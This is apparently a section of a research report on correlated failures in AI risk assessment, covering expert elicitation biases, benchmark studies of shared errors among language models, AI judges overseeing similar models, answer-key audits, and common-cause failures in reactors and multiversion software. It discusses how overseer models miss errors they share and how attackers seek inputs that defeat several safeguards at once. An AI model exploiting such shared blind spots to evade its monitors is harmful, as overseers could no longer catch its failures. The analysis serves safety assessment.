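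Many participants made this mistake, although most could do the necessary arithmetic. Some were close to fully correct and others close to fully naive. The error can push a belief in either direction, depending on what the repeated signal indicates. But in decisions to release an AI model, the repeated signal is usually reassuring, since alarming results tend to stop the release or change its terms.

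Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous capability, and that each of five evaluations misses it with probability 0.2 and never raises a false alarm. If all five find nothing and their errors are independent, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 28,000. If the evaluations always miss the capability together, it is 1 in 46. An assessor who neglects the correlation will report 1 in 28,000 when the true probability may be nearer 1 in 46. Of the errors in this literature, this one most directly corresponds to assuming independence in a risk model, although the participants were not risk experts.

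People also revise their probabilities too little when they get new evidence, at least under some framings of the question. Werner and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which participants judged a person's sex from their height and did not move far enough from even odds. An expert with this tendency who learns that a test badly understated a model's abilities will raise the probability of misuse too little, so the conditional probability will stay too close to the marginal one, as it did for the rainfall experts.

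### Errors that can go either way

People see correlations that they expect and miss others. Chapman and Chapman (1969) studied clinicians who believed that certain inkblot responses revealed facts about a patient's personality. They then showed students inkblot responses paired with patients' characteristics, with no correlation between the supposed signs and the characteristics. The students reported the same links as the clinicians. Such illusory correlation raises estimates of dependence between failures that fit a familiar story, such as a deceptive model and a deceived evaluator. Assessors may leave out the link between two safeguards that depend on the same obscure piece of software, because no familiar story connects them.

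Causal beliefs have a similar effect on conditional probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The probabilities are equal if blue eyes are as common in both generations. Seventy-five participants said they were equal, 69 thought the first was more likely, and 21 thought the second was. If experts behave the same way, they will give higher answers when asked for the probability of an effect given its cause than for the probability of a cause given its effect. Asking for both and comparing the implied joint probabilities would reveal the difference.

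Doctors are known to confuse P(A given B) with P(B given A). Eddy (1982) described a woman whose chance of breast cancer was 1 per cent before she had a positive X-ray. The test detects 79 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 9.6 per cent of healthy women, so her probability of cancer after the positive result is about 8 per cent. Roughly 95 of 100 doctors said about 75 per cent, apparently because they mistook the test's detection rate for the probability of cancer given a positive test.

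For joint risks, the direction of this error depends on which conditional probability the analyst asks for. Suppose again that a test misses a dangerous capability with probability 0.3, that serious misuse has a probability of 0.02, and that both happen with probability 0.015. The probability of misuse given a miss is then 0.05, and the probability of a miss given misuse is 0.75. If the analyst asks for the first and the expert gives the second, the calculated joint probability is 0.225, which is 15 times too high. The analyst can detect this mistake with the Fréchet bounds, which cap the joint probability at 0.02. If the analyst asks for the second and the expert gives the first, the result is 0.001, which is 15 times too low and even below the 0.006 implied by independence, but the Fréchet bounds do not rule it out.

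The confusion does no harm when the two events have equal marginal probabilities, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal too. This is a practical reason to ask about the same percentile of both quantities, as the rainfall study did in its first question.

Since the errors differ in direction, an analyst cannot correct experts' answers by a standard factor. The same person might overestimate the probability of a detailed attack scenario and also treat five similar evaluations as independent.

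### What improves the answers

Changing how a question is presented can reduce these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. Enke and Zimmermann found that drawing participants' attention to the underlying independent signals greatly reduced correlation neglect. Werner and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which experts gave much more coherent conditional probabilities once they could fill in a table of joint probabilities.

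Training and feedback also help. After receiving both, Clemen's students became more accurate at judging dependence in statistical formats, such as stating a correlation directly. Weather forecasters, who regularly learn how their judgements turned out, became good judges of correlation. People assessing AI risk could get comparable feedback only on minor failures, for example by predicting how often two safeguards will fail on the same test inputs.

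The most encouraging result comes from flood experts. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025), seven experts judged the correlations between the flows of ten tributaries of the Meuse. They drew a network using software that showed which correlations were still possible and what each one meant as a conditional probability. All seven experts' estimates agreed well with the correlations observed in 106 periods of high water on nine of the tributaries.

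These were floods, so the result bears on dependence under stress. But the experts judged one correlation per link and used a Gaussian copula, and Rongen and colleagues did not ask about tail dependence. The task also suited the experts unusually well, because neighbouring rivers rise when the same rain falls on them, and a hydrologist can see on a map which rivers are neighbours. AI assessors have no comparable way to see which models share a weakness.

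Averaging several people's answers makes them more accurate. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding experts generally helps much more than asking one expert in several ways, and that averaging only the best performers helps most. In the Alabama exercise, combining the two best participants on the correlation questions raised the score from 0.87 to 0.95. However, the analysts used the same questions to choose those two and to score the combination, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. All eight rainfall experts overestimated heavy rain in short showers, so no weighted average of their answers could have been right.

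Language models can now supply such forecasts in large numbers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked models related questions and checked whether the answers obeyed rules such as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). They measured each violation by the profit a trader could make by betting against the answers, and found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Even with better models, though, the test cannot show that a forecaster judges dependence well, because a forecaster who treats every pair of events as independent and multiplies their marginal probabilities passes it perfectly.

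## What tests of language models show about shared errors

Experts who judge the dependence between AI failures have no catastrophes to check their answers against, but they can use ordinary mistakes. Researchers have records of how hundreds of language models answered the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so they can count how often models err on the same question. These counts show that models from different developers share far more errors than they would if they erred independently. The size of the excess is uncertain because a mistake in a benchmark's answer key makes every model appear to fail at once.

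### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from astronomy to law.

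On HELM, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they agreed on the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5 per cent of the pairs on HELM.

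This agreement rate differs from the pairwise error correlation because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. If two models each miss 20 per cent of questions, they might both miss the same 20 per cent or have only 1 per cent in common, and the agreement rate could be 60 per cent in either case. When one model checks another's answers, the dangerous case is when both give the same wrong answer, since different wrong answers would at least reveal a disagreement. If two models guard the same system, an attack gets through whenever both fail, whether or not they fail in the same way.

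Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Someone who does not know the capital of Australia is more likely to pick Sydney than Perth, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences between wrong options. Agreement above the random rate shows that models choose the same tempting wrong options, but two people who had studied separately might do the same.

On Hugging Face, two models agreed more often if they came from the same company (by 7 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 8 points). On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 14 points more often than two average ones. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

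Some links between models are not public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A buyer who assumed these models were independent because different companies made them would have got nearly the same errors from both on these questions.

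Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants and each interviews its top quarter. If the firms' rankings were random and independent, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Assuming independence can therefore badly underestimate the probability of a joint outcome. Part of the excess is legitimate, since accurate models should agree on which applicants are unsuitable, and the simulation does not measure how much comes from error.

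### Similar mistakes and AI judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80 per cent accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.65. If they agree on 80 per cent of questions, CAPA, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and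 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options) and Big-Bench Hard. CAPA was only slightly higher on difficult questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

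Goel and colleagues also tested AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as right 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was the more accurate of the two, scoring 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for each judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

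Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This matters for the missed-capability case because a developer who uses one model to evaluate another will tend to miss problems that neither model detects.

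### The 67-model study and its audit

Agreement rates and CAPA do not show how often all the models in a large group fail on the same question. Josef Chen counted this directly in June 2026, using 67 models from 21 providers. The rate limits the accuracy of any system that passes on one model's answer, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. If all the models fail on the same 5 per cent of questions, no such system can exceed 95 per cent accuracy.

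On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen found 17 (5.2 per cent) that all 67 language models got wrong. A one-factor Gaussian model predicted 2.1 per cent, and a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. The one-factor prediction matched the data for pairs of language models but fell further below it as the group grew, and for all 67 it was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

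A common shock produces this pattern. Chen found it again on a harder set of mathematics problems, on competition programming, and on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark with the answer options removed. When the options were restored, the models never all failed the same science question. Chen concluded that models fail together on open-ended tasks but seldom on multiple-choice ones.

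In September 2026, Chen published an audit on the study's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). It traced all 17 MATH-500 failures to evaluation errors. In 16 cases the grading was defective, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. In the remaining case an answer had been cut short. With these errors corrected, the co-failure rate fell from 5.2 per cent to zero.

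| Test | Every model wrong, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | none |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | none |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 of 54 |
| GPQA, options removed | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

The other corrections had different causes. Most of the ten science questions could not be answered without their answer options, so Chen reran the comparison on 54 questions that could be answered without them. Some programming problems accept several correct outputs, and once special checkers allowed for these, at least one model solved each problem. Raters who did not know the results judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

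The new figures still depend on how strict the marking is. Five AI judges graded the science answers. If all five must accept an answer for it to count as correct, there are 4 questions out of 54 that no model gets right. Under a more lenient rule, at least one model gets each question right.

The best single model scored 83.6 per cent on MATH-500 in June and 98.8 per cent in the corrected data, so the grader had probably also rejected correct answers on dozens of questions beyond those that every model missed. The project page presents the corrected run as the paper's own, and the 5.2 per cent figure in the June version is unsuitable for a risk model. Chen's mathematical results still hold, including the accuracy ceiling and the proof that correlations between pairs cannot determine the co-failure rate.

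### A broken test looks like a common shock

The common-shock model described earlier explains the mistake. Every model is certain to fail a question whose reference answer cannot be matched, just as every copy fails when a shock occurs. As models are added, the co-failure rate therefore settles at the share of broken questions. A researcher who adds capable models to find their common blind spots ends up measuring the quality of the test.

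A table of passes and failures looks the same under both explanations, so no analysis of the marks can separate them. As Chen puts it, "The signature identifies a common mode, not its cause". To find the cause, somebody has to read the questions.

A faulty answer key can make models appear to share errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found 160 questions on MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong according to the key. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, but for six of those seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimity was therefore better evidence of a fault in the key than of a shared error. Bradley considered these cases exceptional and the key correct for most questions. If so, the models of 2024 did share some real failures.

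Finding the same result on a second benchmark is weaker confirmation than it seems, because later benchmarks can inherit errors from earlier ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents such errors, including faulty answer keys from MMLU-Pro, sometimes repeated across many generated variants of one question. Chen's June result appeared to hold on two sets of mathematics problems, but after the audit it no longer held on either.

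Expert review reduces such faults but does not eliminate them. Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified to exclude those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that problems remained, and describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. OpenAI encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' success rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark for likely flaws. As models improve, the tasks they still fail are increasingly ones whose tests may be faulty.

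Wrong answer keys could also produce a trend like the one that Kim et al. and Goel et al. found, in which more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Both teams took the benchmarks' answer keys as given. Suppose that 3 per cent of ten-option questions have a wrong key, and that two models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If each model answers half the questions correctly, they give the same answer to 13 per cent of the questions on which both are marked wrong, slightly above the 11 per cent expected by chance. If each answers 90 per cent correctly, that figure rises to 65 per cent, because most of the shared answers marked wrong are in fact correct. CAPA rises from 0.02 to 0.20, although the models share no more errors than chance would produce.

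Wrong answer keys cannot explain most of what the two teams measured. Llama-3.1-70B, a strong open model of the period, scored about 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro. At that accuracy, wrong keys add only two points to the agreement rate, far too few to raise it from 13 to 42 per cent. But the effect grows quickly as accuracy rises. Anyone who repeated these studies on the models of late 2026 without checking the keys could report a steep rise in shared errors, when most of the added "errors" were correct answers that the keys marked wrong.

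### Panels of judges

The same doubt affects studies of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models on about 1,000 items and found an average pairwise error correlation of 0.39, with individual pairs between 0.16 and 0.60. A standard formula converts the average into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This number measures how much averaging reduces random variation. Like any statistic based on pairs of judges, it does not determine how often the whole panel fails, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports the direct count. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

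That count measures shared error only if the 51 reference labels are right. Some evidence suggests that the errors reflect more than random mistakes in the labels. In 51 per cent of the cases that every judge got wrong, the judges chose "contradiction" when the reference label was something else, although only 16.5 per cent of all reference labels are "contradiction". A bias common to the judges would produce this pattern, but so would a labelling rule that defined "contradiction" more narrowly than the judges did.

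In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They gave 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of claims, exactly one of them true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both claims in the same pair share an error.

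The count is a lower limit, because two models can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct pair of answers. When Gorbett and colleagues used the true labels, they found that up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. From the contradictions alone, they could prove that at least 11 per cent were false. The method still relies on well-constructed pairs, but an ambiguous claim is easier to spot than a wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem.

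The same study also used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true, to examine whether an overseer should choose a second model from a different family. Pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

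The joint-probability formula shows why. If two models each wrongly accept 20 per cent of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 points, for a total of 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that total by only 1.6 points, or about a sixth. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing an overseer, which is sound advice for errors this common. Correlation matters more for rare errors. If each model accepted one false claim in 1,000, almost all the joint probability would come from the correlation, and the same reduction in correlation would lower the joint probability by 28 per cent.

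### Whether voting helps

If models from different developers share errors, measuring how differently the models work might be a better way to choose combinations than picking different developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) proposed such a measure. Tieman and Markou collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. If two texts take up 1,000 bytes each when compressed separately and 1,500 when compressed together, the second adds 500 bytes to the first, and their distance is 500/1,000, or 0.5. Texts with more structure in common have a smaller distance.

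The length of a response and the characters it uses also affect compression. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not predict. They call this remainder, which reflects the order and structure of the responses, inferred generative-process diversity.

Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten benchmarks, asking every question five times. More diverse pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers, even after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the models' responses were in meaning. The average partial rank correlation was −0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. It weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with two stronger measures of meaning. Even a correlation of −0.22 explains only about 5 per cent of the variation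 between pairs that remains after these adjustments.

For groups of five models, the outcome measured was the convergent failure rate, which is the share of cases where all five give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where all five are wrong. It differs from the co-failure rate, which is how often all five are wrong. If five models all fail on 4 questions in 100 and all give the same wrong answer on 2 of those, the co-failure rate is 4 per cent and the convergent failure rate is 50 per cent.

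Tieman and Markou corrected this rate for chance by using the wrong answers of the other 33 models to each question. This offers some protection against faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong and every capable model gives the same correct answer, the expected agreement is close to 100 per cent, so the question adds almost nothing to the corrected rate. But the correction also removes genuine misconceptions common to all models, so the corrected rate can show whether five particular models are more alike than the rest but not how often the whole population shares a misconception.

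From the 501,942 possible groups of five, the researchers selected the 200 most diverse for each benchmark and compared them with random groups of similar accuracy. The corrected convergent failure rate was 0.040 lower in the diverse groups (interval for the difference −0.092 to 0.011). When the researchers also kept similarity of meaning within a narrow band, the rate was 0.017 lower (−0.039 to 0.004). Both intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that the diverse groups converge less often on the same wrong answer.

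The results for voting were clearer. When at least three of the five models had to agree, choosing models for their diversity reduced wrong answers by about a tenth, from 12.7 per 100 questions in the comparison groups to 11.4 in the diverse groups. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6, and all five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100. When four answers had to match, the diverse groups mostly abstained more often, and they gave no fewer wrong answers when Tieman and Markou compared groups that answered the same share of questions.

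A majority vote that includes weaker models can be less accurate than its best member. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

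The 15 models scored 75 per cent on average, and their majority vote, at 84 per cent, beat 11 of them. Both weak models and shared errors lowered the vote's score. If 15 models with the same average had erred independently, the majority would have been correct on at least 98 per cent of questions. Most of the gap between 98 and 84 per cent comes from models failing on the same questions.

When models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shared misconceptions, but they do not report how often it would happen by chance. If the number is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it will be high whenever few models fail, whether or not they share misconceptions. With two failing models, for example, it cannot be below 50 per cent.

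All 15 models failed on five questions, and Manrique and colleagues examined these along with the next hardest five. One of the five depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. The correct option for the other two was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a concrete answer instead. Only this tendency is plausibly a weakness that the models share. One of the next five questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Legal experts had reviewed every question before the test, but in most areas of law there was only one evaluator, so no second person labelled the answers independently.

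### From exam questions to catastrophes

The error correlations in these studies depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Suppose two models each miss 20 per cent of a test, with an error correlation of 0.36. Adding an equal number of questions that both models always answer correctly would halve the joint failure rate and raise the correlation to 0.43, though neither model would have changed. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs a system meets in use, and benchmarks are not presented as samples of those inputs. An assessor who takes 0.39 from a panel of judges and puts it into a model of failing safeguards is using a figure specific to a particular set of questions.

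Most of these tests cannot measure rare failures. Chen's corrected count of zero in 330 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true co-failure rate of up to 1.1 per cent. A rate of 1.1 per cent would have little effect on the accuracy of a mathematics tool, but it would be a serious safety problem in a system that handles a million requests a day, where it would mean 11,000 joint failures daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 questions without a single joint failure. Every question would also need a sound answer key, because three bad questions would be enough to produce an apparent rate of 1 in 10,000.

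Wrong answers about law or chemistry are also a different kind of failure from helping a criminal or behaving differently when a model recognises a test. Wrong answers mostly reflect what a model knows and how well it reasons, while the other failures also depend on its safety training and the safeguards around it. Two models could therefore share many factual errors but refuse different harmful requests, or share few but be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Tieman and Markou leave to future work the study of agents that use tools and exchange messages. In such systems, one model's mistake can become another's input.

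Attackers search for inputs that defeat several safeguards at once, but benchmark authors do not. In Chen's corrected mathematics tests, the 67 models never all failed the same question, but nobody had written the questions to make them all fail. A low co-failure rate on fixed questions therefore gives little reassurance about deliberate attacks. A high rate could come from errors in the answer key.

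Given this evidence, an assessor should not treat two models' ordinary errors as independent just because different companies made the models, or count nine agreeing judges as nine separate checks. To learn about harmful failures, developers would have to run several models on the same harmful requests, including requests adapted to get past them, and read every case in which all the models failed.

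## Coincident failures recorded in reactors, software and deployed AI

Nuclear engineers have recorded coincident failures, such as two emergency pumps failing together, for half a century. In modelling these failures, they faced many of the choices that AI assessors face now. Such failures are also harder to dispute than wrong answers on a benchmark, which harm nobody.

### Reactors and the first guesses about common causes

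The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 and published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 1975, was the first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear power stations. Norman Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. After analysing two American plants, the team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

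The fault trees captured some of the dependence, since a power supply shared by two pumps appeared in both pumps' trees. For common causes that nobody could trace, the team estimated the joint probability as the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of a lower limit, which assumed independence, and an upper limit, the upper Fréchet bound. For two components that each fail with probability 0.001, the limits are 1 and 1,000 joint failures per million cases, so the estimate is 32. For three such components, the lower limit drops to 0.001 per million and the estimate to 1.

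Under this rule, the joint probability of a pair of failures is p^1.5. The tail order is therefore 1.5, the same as for a Gaussian copula with ρ = 1/3, so the team in effect assumed that the failures become independent in the extreme. No failure records supported the choice of midpoint, and the two limits for a pair differed by a factor of a thousand.

A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Commission in 1978. It approved of the study's event trees and fault trees but criticised its inability to quantify common causes adequately. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated". In January 1979, the Commission said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

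By then, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had shown that a list of components can leave out ways for them to fail together. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited the foam sealing around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged about 1,600 cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Those systems had separate pumps and valves, but their cables ran close together. Operators used pumps outside the emergency cooling systems to keep the core covered with water.

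The final version of WASH-1400 added a rough calculation, made only after the fire, in which such a fire had about a fifth as much potential to melt a core as all other causes combined. The plant's drawings had always shown the cable routes, but an analyst would have seen why they mattered only after thinking of fire. In an AI system, the counterpart of the cable tray might be a logging service or a set of test questions that several safeguards use but that nobody lists as a safeguard.

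### Counting shared failures

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that hit all the redundant components, while the rest are independent. (This β is a share of failures, not the co-failure rate β(m) of the earlier shock model.) If each component fails with probability Q, then

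P(all m fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^m

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes make all components fail together 100 times in a million, and each component fails independently another 900 times. Two components fail together 101 times in a million, compared with once if all failures were independent. Adding a third component reduces the rate of total failure only to 100 in a million, whereas under independence it would make total failure a thousand times rarer.

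This is the common-shock model with a shock probability of βQ. The tail dependence coefficient of a pair is then β, provided that β stays the same as failures become rarer, but β may change. For example, if engineers make independent failures ten times rarer and leave the shared causes unchanged, Q falls from 0.001 to 0.00019 and β rises from 0.1 to 0.53. The pair still fails together about 100 times in a million, but an assessor who kept the old β would report 19.

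The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu dropped this assumption in the alpha-factor model of 1987. For a group of m components, α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. If all the components undergo tests at the same time, the probability that one event disables a particular set of k components is

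Q_k = k × α_k × Q / (C(m − 1, k − 1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m))

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components.

Suppose a group of three pumps has had 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three. That makes 107 pump failures, or about 36 per pump. If each pump fails once in 1,000 tests, the record covers about 35,700 tests of the group, and the two triple failures amount to about 56 per million tests. The beta-factor model treats all 12 pump failures from events that disabled more than one pump as part of triple failures, so β is 12/107, or about 0.11. The table gives failures per million tests under each method.

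| Method | All three pumps fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.001 | 3 |
| WASH-1400's geometric mean | 1 | 93 |
| Beta factor | 112 | 115 |
| Alpha factor | 56 | 143 |

The simpler beta-factor model doubles the rate of triple failure but understates how often at least two pumps fail. It therefore underestimates the risk if the plant needs two working pumps out of three.

No single plant has enough shared failures to estimate these shares, so analysts pool events from many plants. The Commission's 1988 guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, gives β factors from American experience of about 0.03 for auxiliary feedwater pumps, 0.05 for diesel generators and 0.19 for the breakers that shut a reactor down. The average is about 0.1. Pooling takes judgement, because an analyst must decide from each report whether the same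 cause could have affected the plant under assessment. If two pumps failed and a third was in poor condition, the analyst might count the event as 0.7 of a double failure and 0.3 of a triple.

Shared failures can also go unnoticed. In February 1983, both automatic shutdown breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed the earlier failure, because an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment.

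AI developers could adopt this way of counting with little change by recording, for every safeguard failure, how many other safeguards failed on the same input, including cases where a person happened to intervene. The reactor values of β would transfer poorly, however. Many pump failures come from wear or damage in a single pump, whereas model weights do not wear out and a flaw in them is present in every copy, so β could be close to 1 on identical inputs. Reactor components also stay in service for decades, while developers replace their models within months. AI safeguards must also withstand adversaries who search for inputs that defeat them all at once, a threat that reactor pumps do not face.

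Even for nuclear power, there is little data on catastrophes. The world's power reactors have operated for some 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate in WASH-1400, about one core should have melted in that time, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five. The comparison is loose because the estimate came from two American designs. Three of the five cores melted because of one tsunami, which left a single emergency diesel generator working across Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors. A β of 0.05 for diesel generators does not cover such an event, and plant assessors are supposed to model floods and earthquakes separately.

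### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson supplied real data for the Eckhardt–Lee theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine used the same specification to separately write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

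Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate. If version i fails with probability p_i, and the versions are independent, then

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

where P(none fails) is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i), and P(exactly one fails) is the sum, over all versions, of p_i times the other versions' (1 − p_j). This predicts about 126 cases in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations too many, and rejected independence.

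Majority voting among three versions still reduced failures 19-fold, from an average of 698 per million tests for a single version to 37. If failures had been independent, the reduction would have been about 650-fold. Only two versions failed in 551 of the 1,255 cases, and no more than eight of the 27 failed on any one test. This pattern looks like the effect of inputs that vary in difficulty, not of a common shock.

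The researchers traced the failures to particular mistakes in the code, which most benchmark studies of shared error have not done. For instance, several programmers had compared angles in a way that lost numerical precision. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programs failed together even though their mistakes were logically unrelated, because the same unusual inputs exposed both. A code review that looked only for identical bugs would have missed those pairs.

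The result provoked a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had championed multi-version programming. Critics objected that the programmers were students, that the experiment did not follow the method's development rules, and that the versions had been tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had tested only whether failures are independent, and had never claimed that multi-version programming was useless. They added that the method's proponents had also used students in their experiments. They seem to be right about independence, since a NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 versions from four universities, published in 1991, also found more coincident failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

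The critics' stronger point is that a 19-fold gain measured on one small problem with one group of programmers may not hold elsewhere, including for AI. The experiment gives good reason to reject the assumption that models from different developers fail independently, but it provides no estimate of how dependent their failures are. AI models are probably worse off in one respect because, unlike the 27 programs, they learn from largely the same text.

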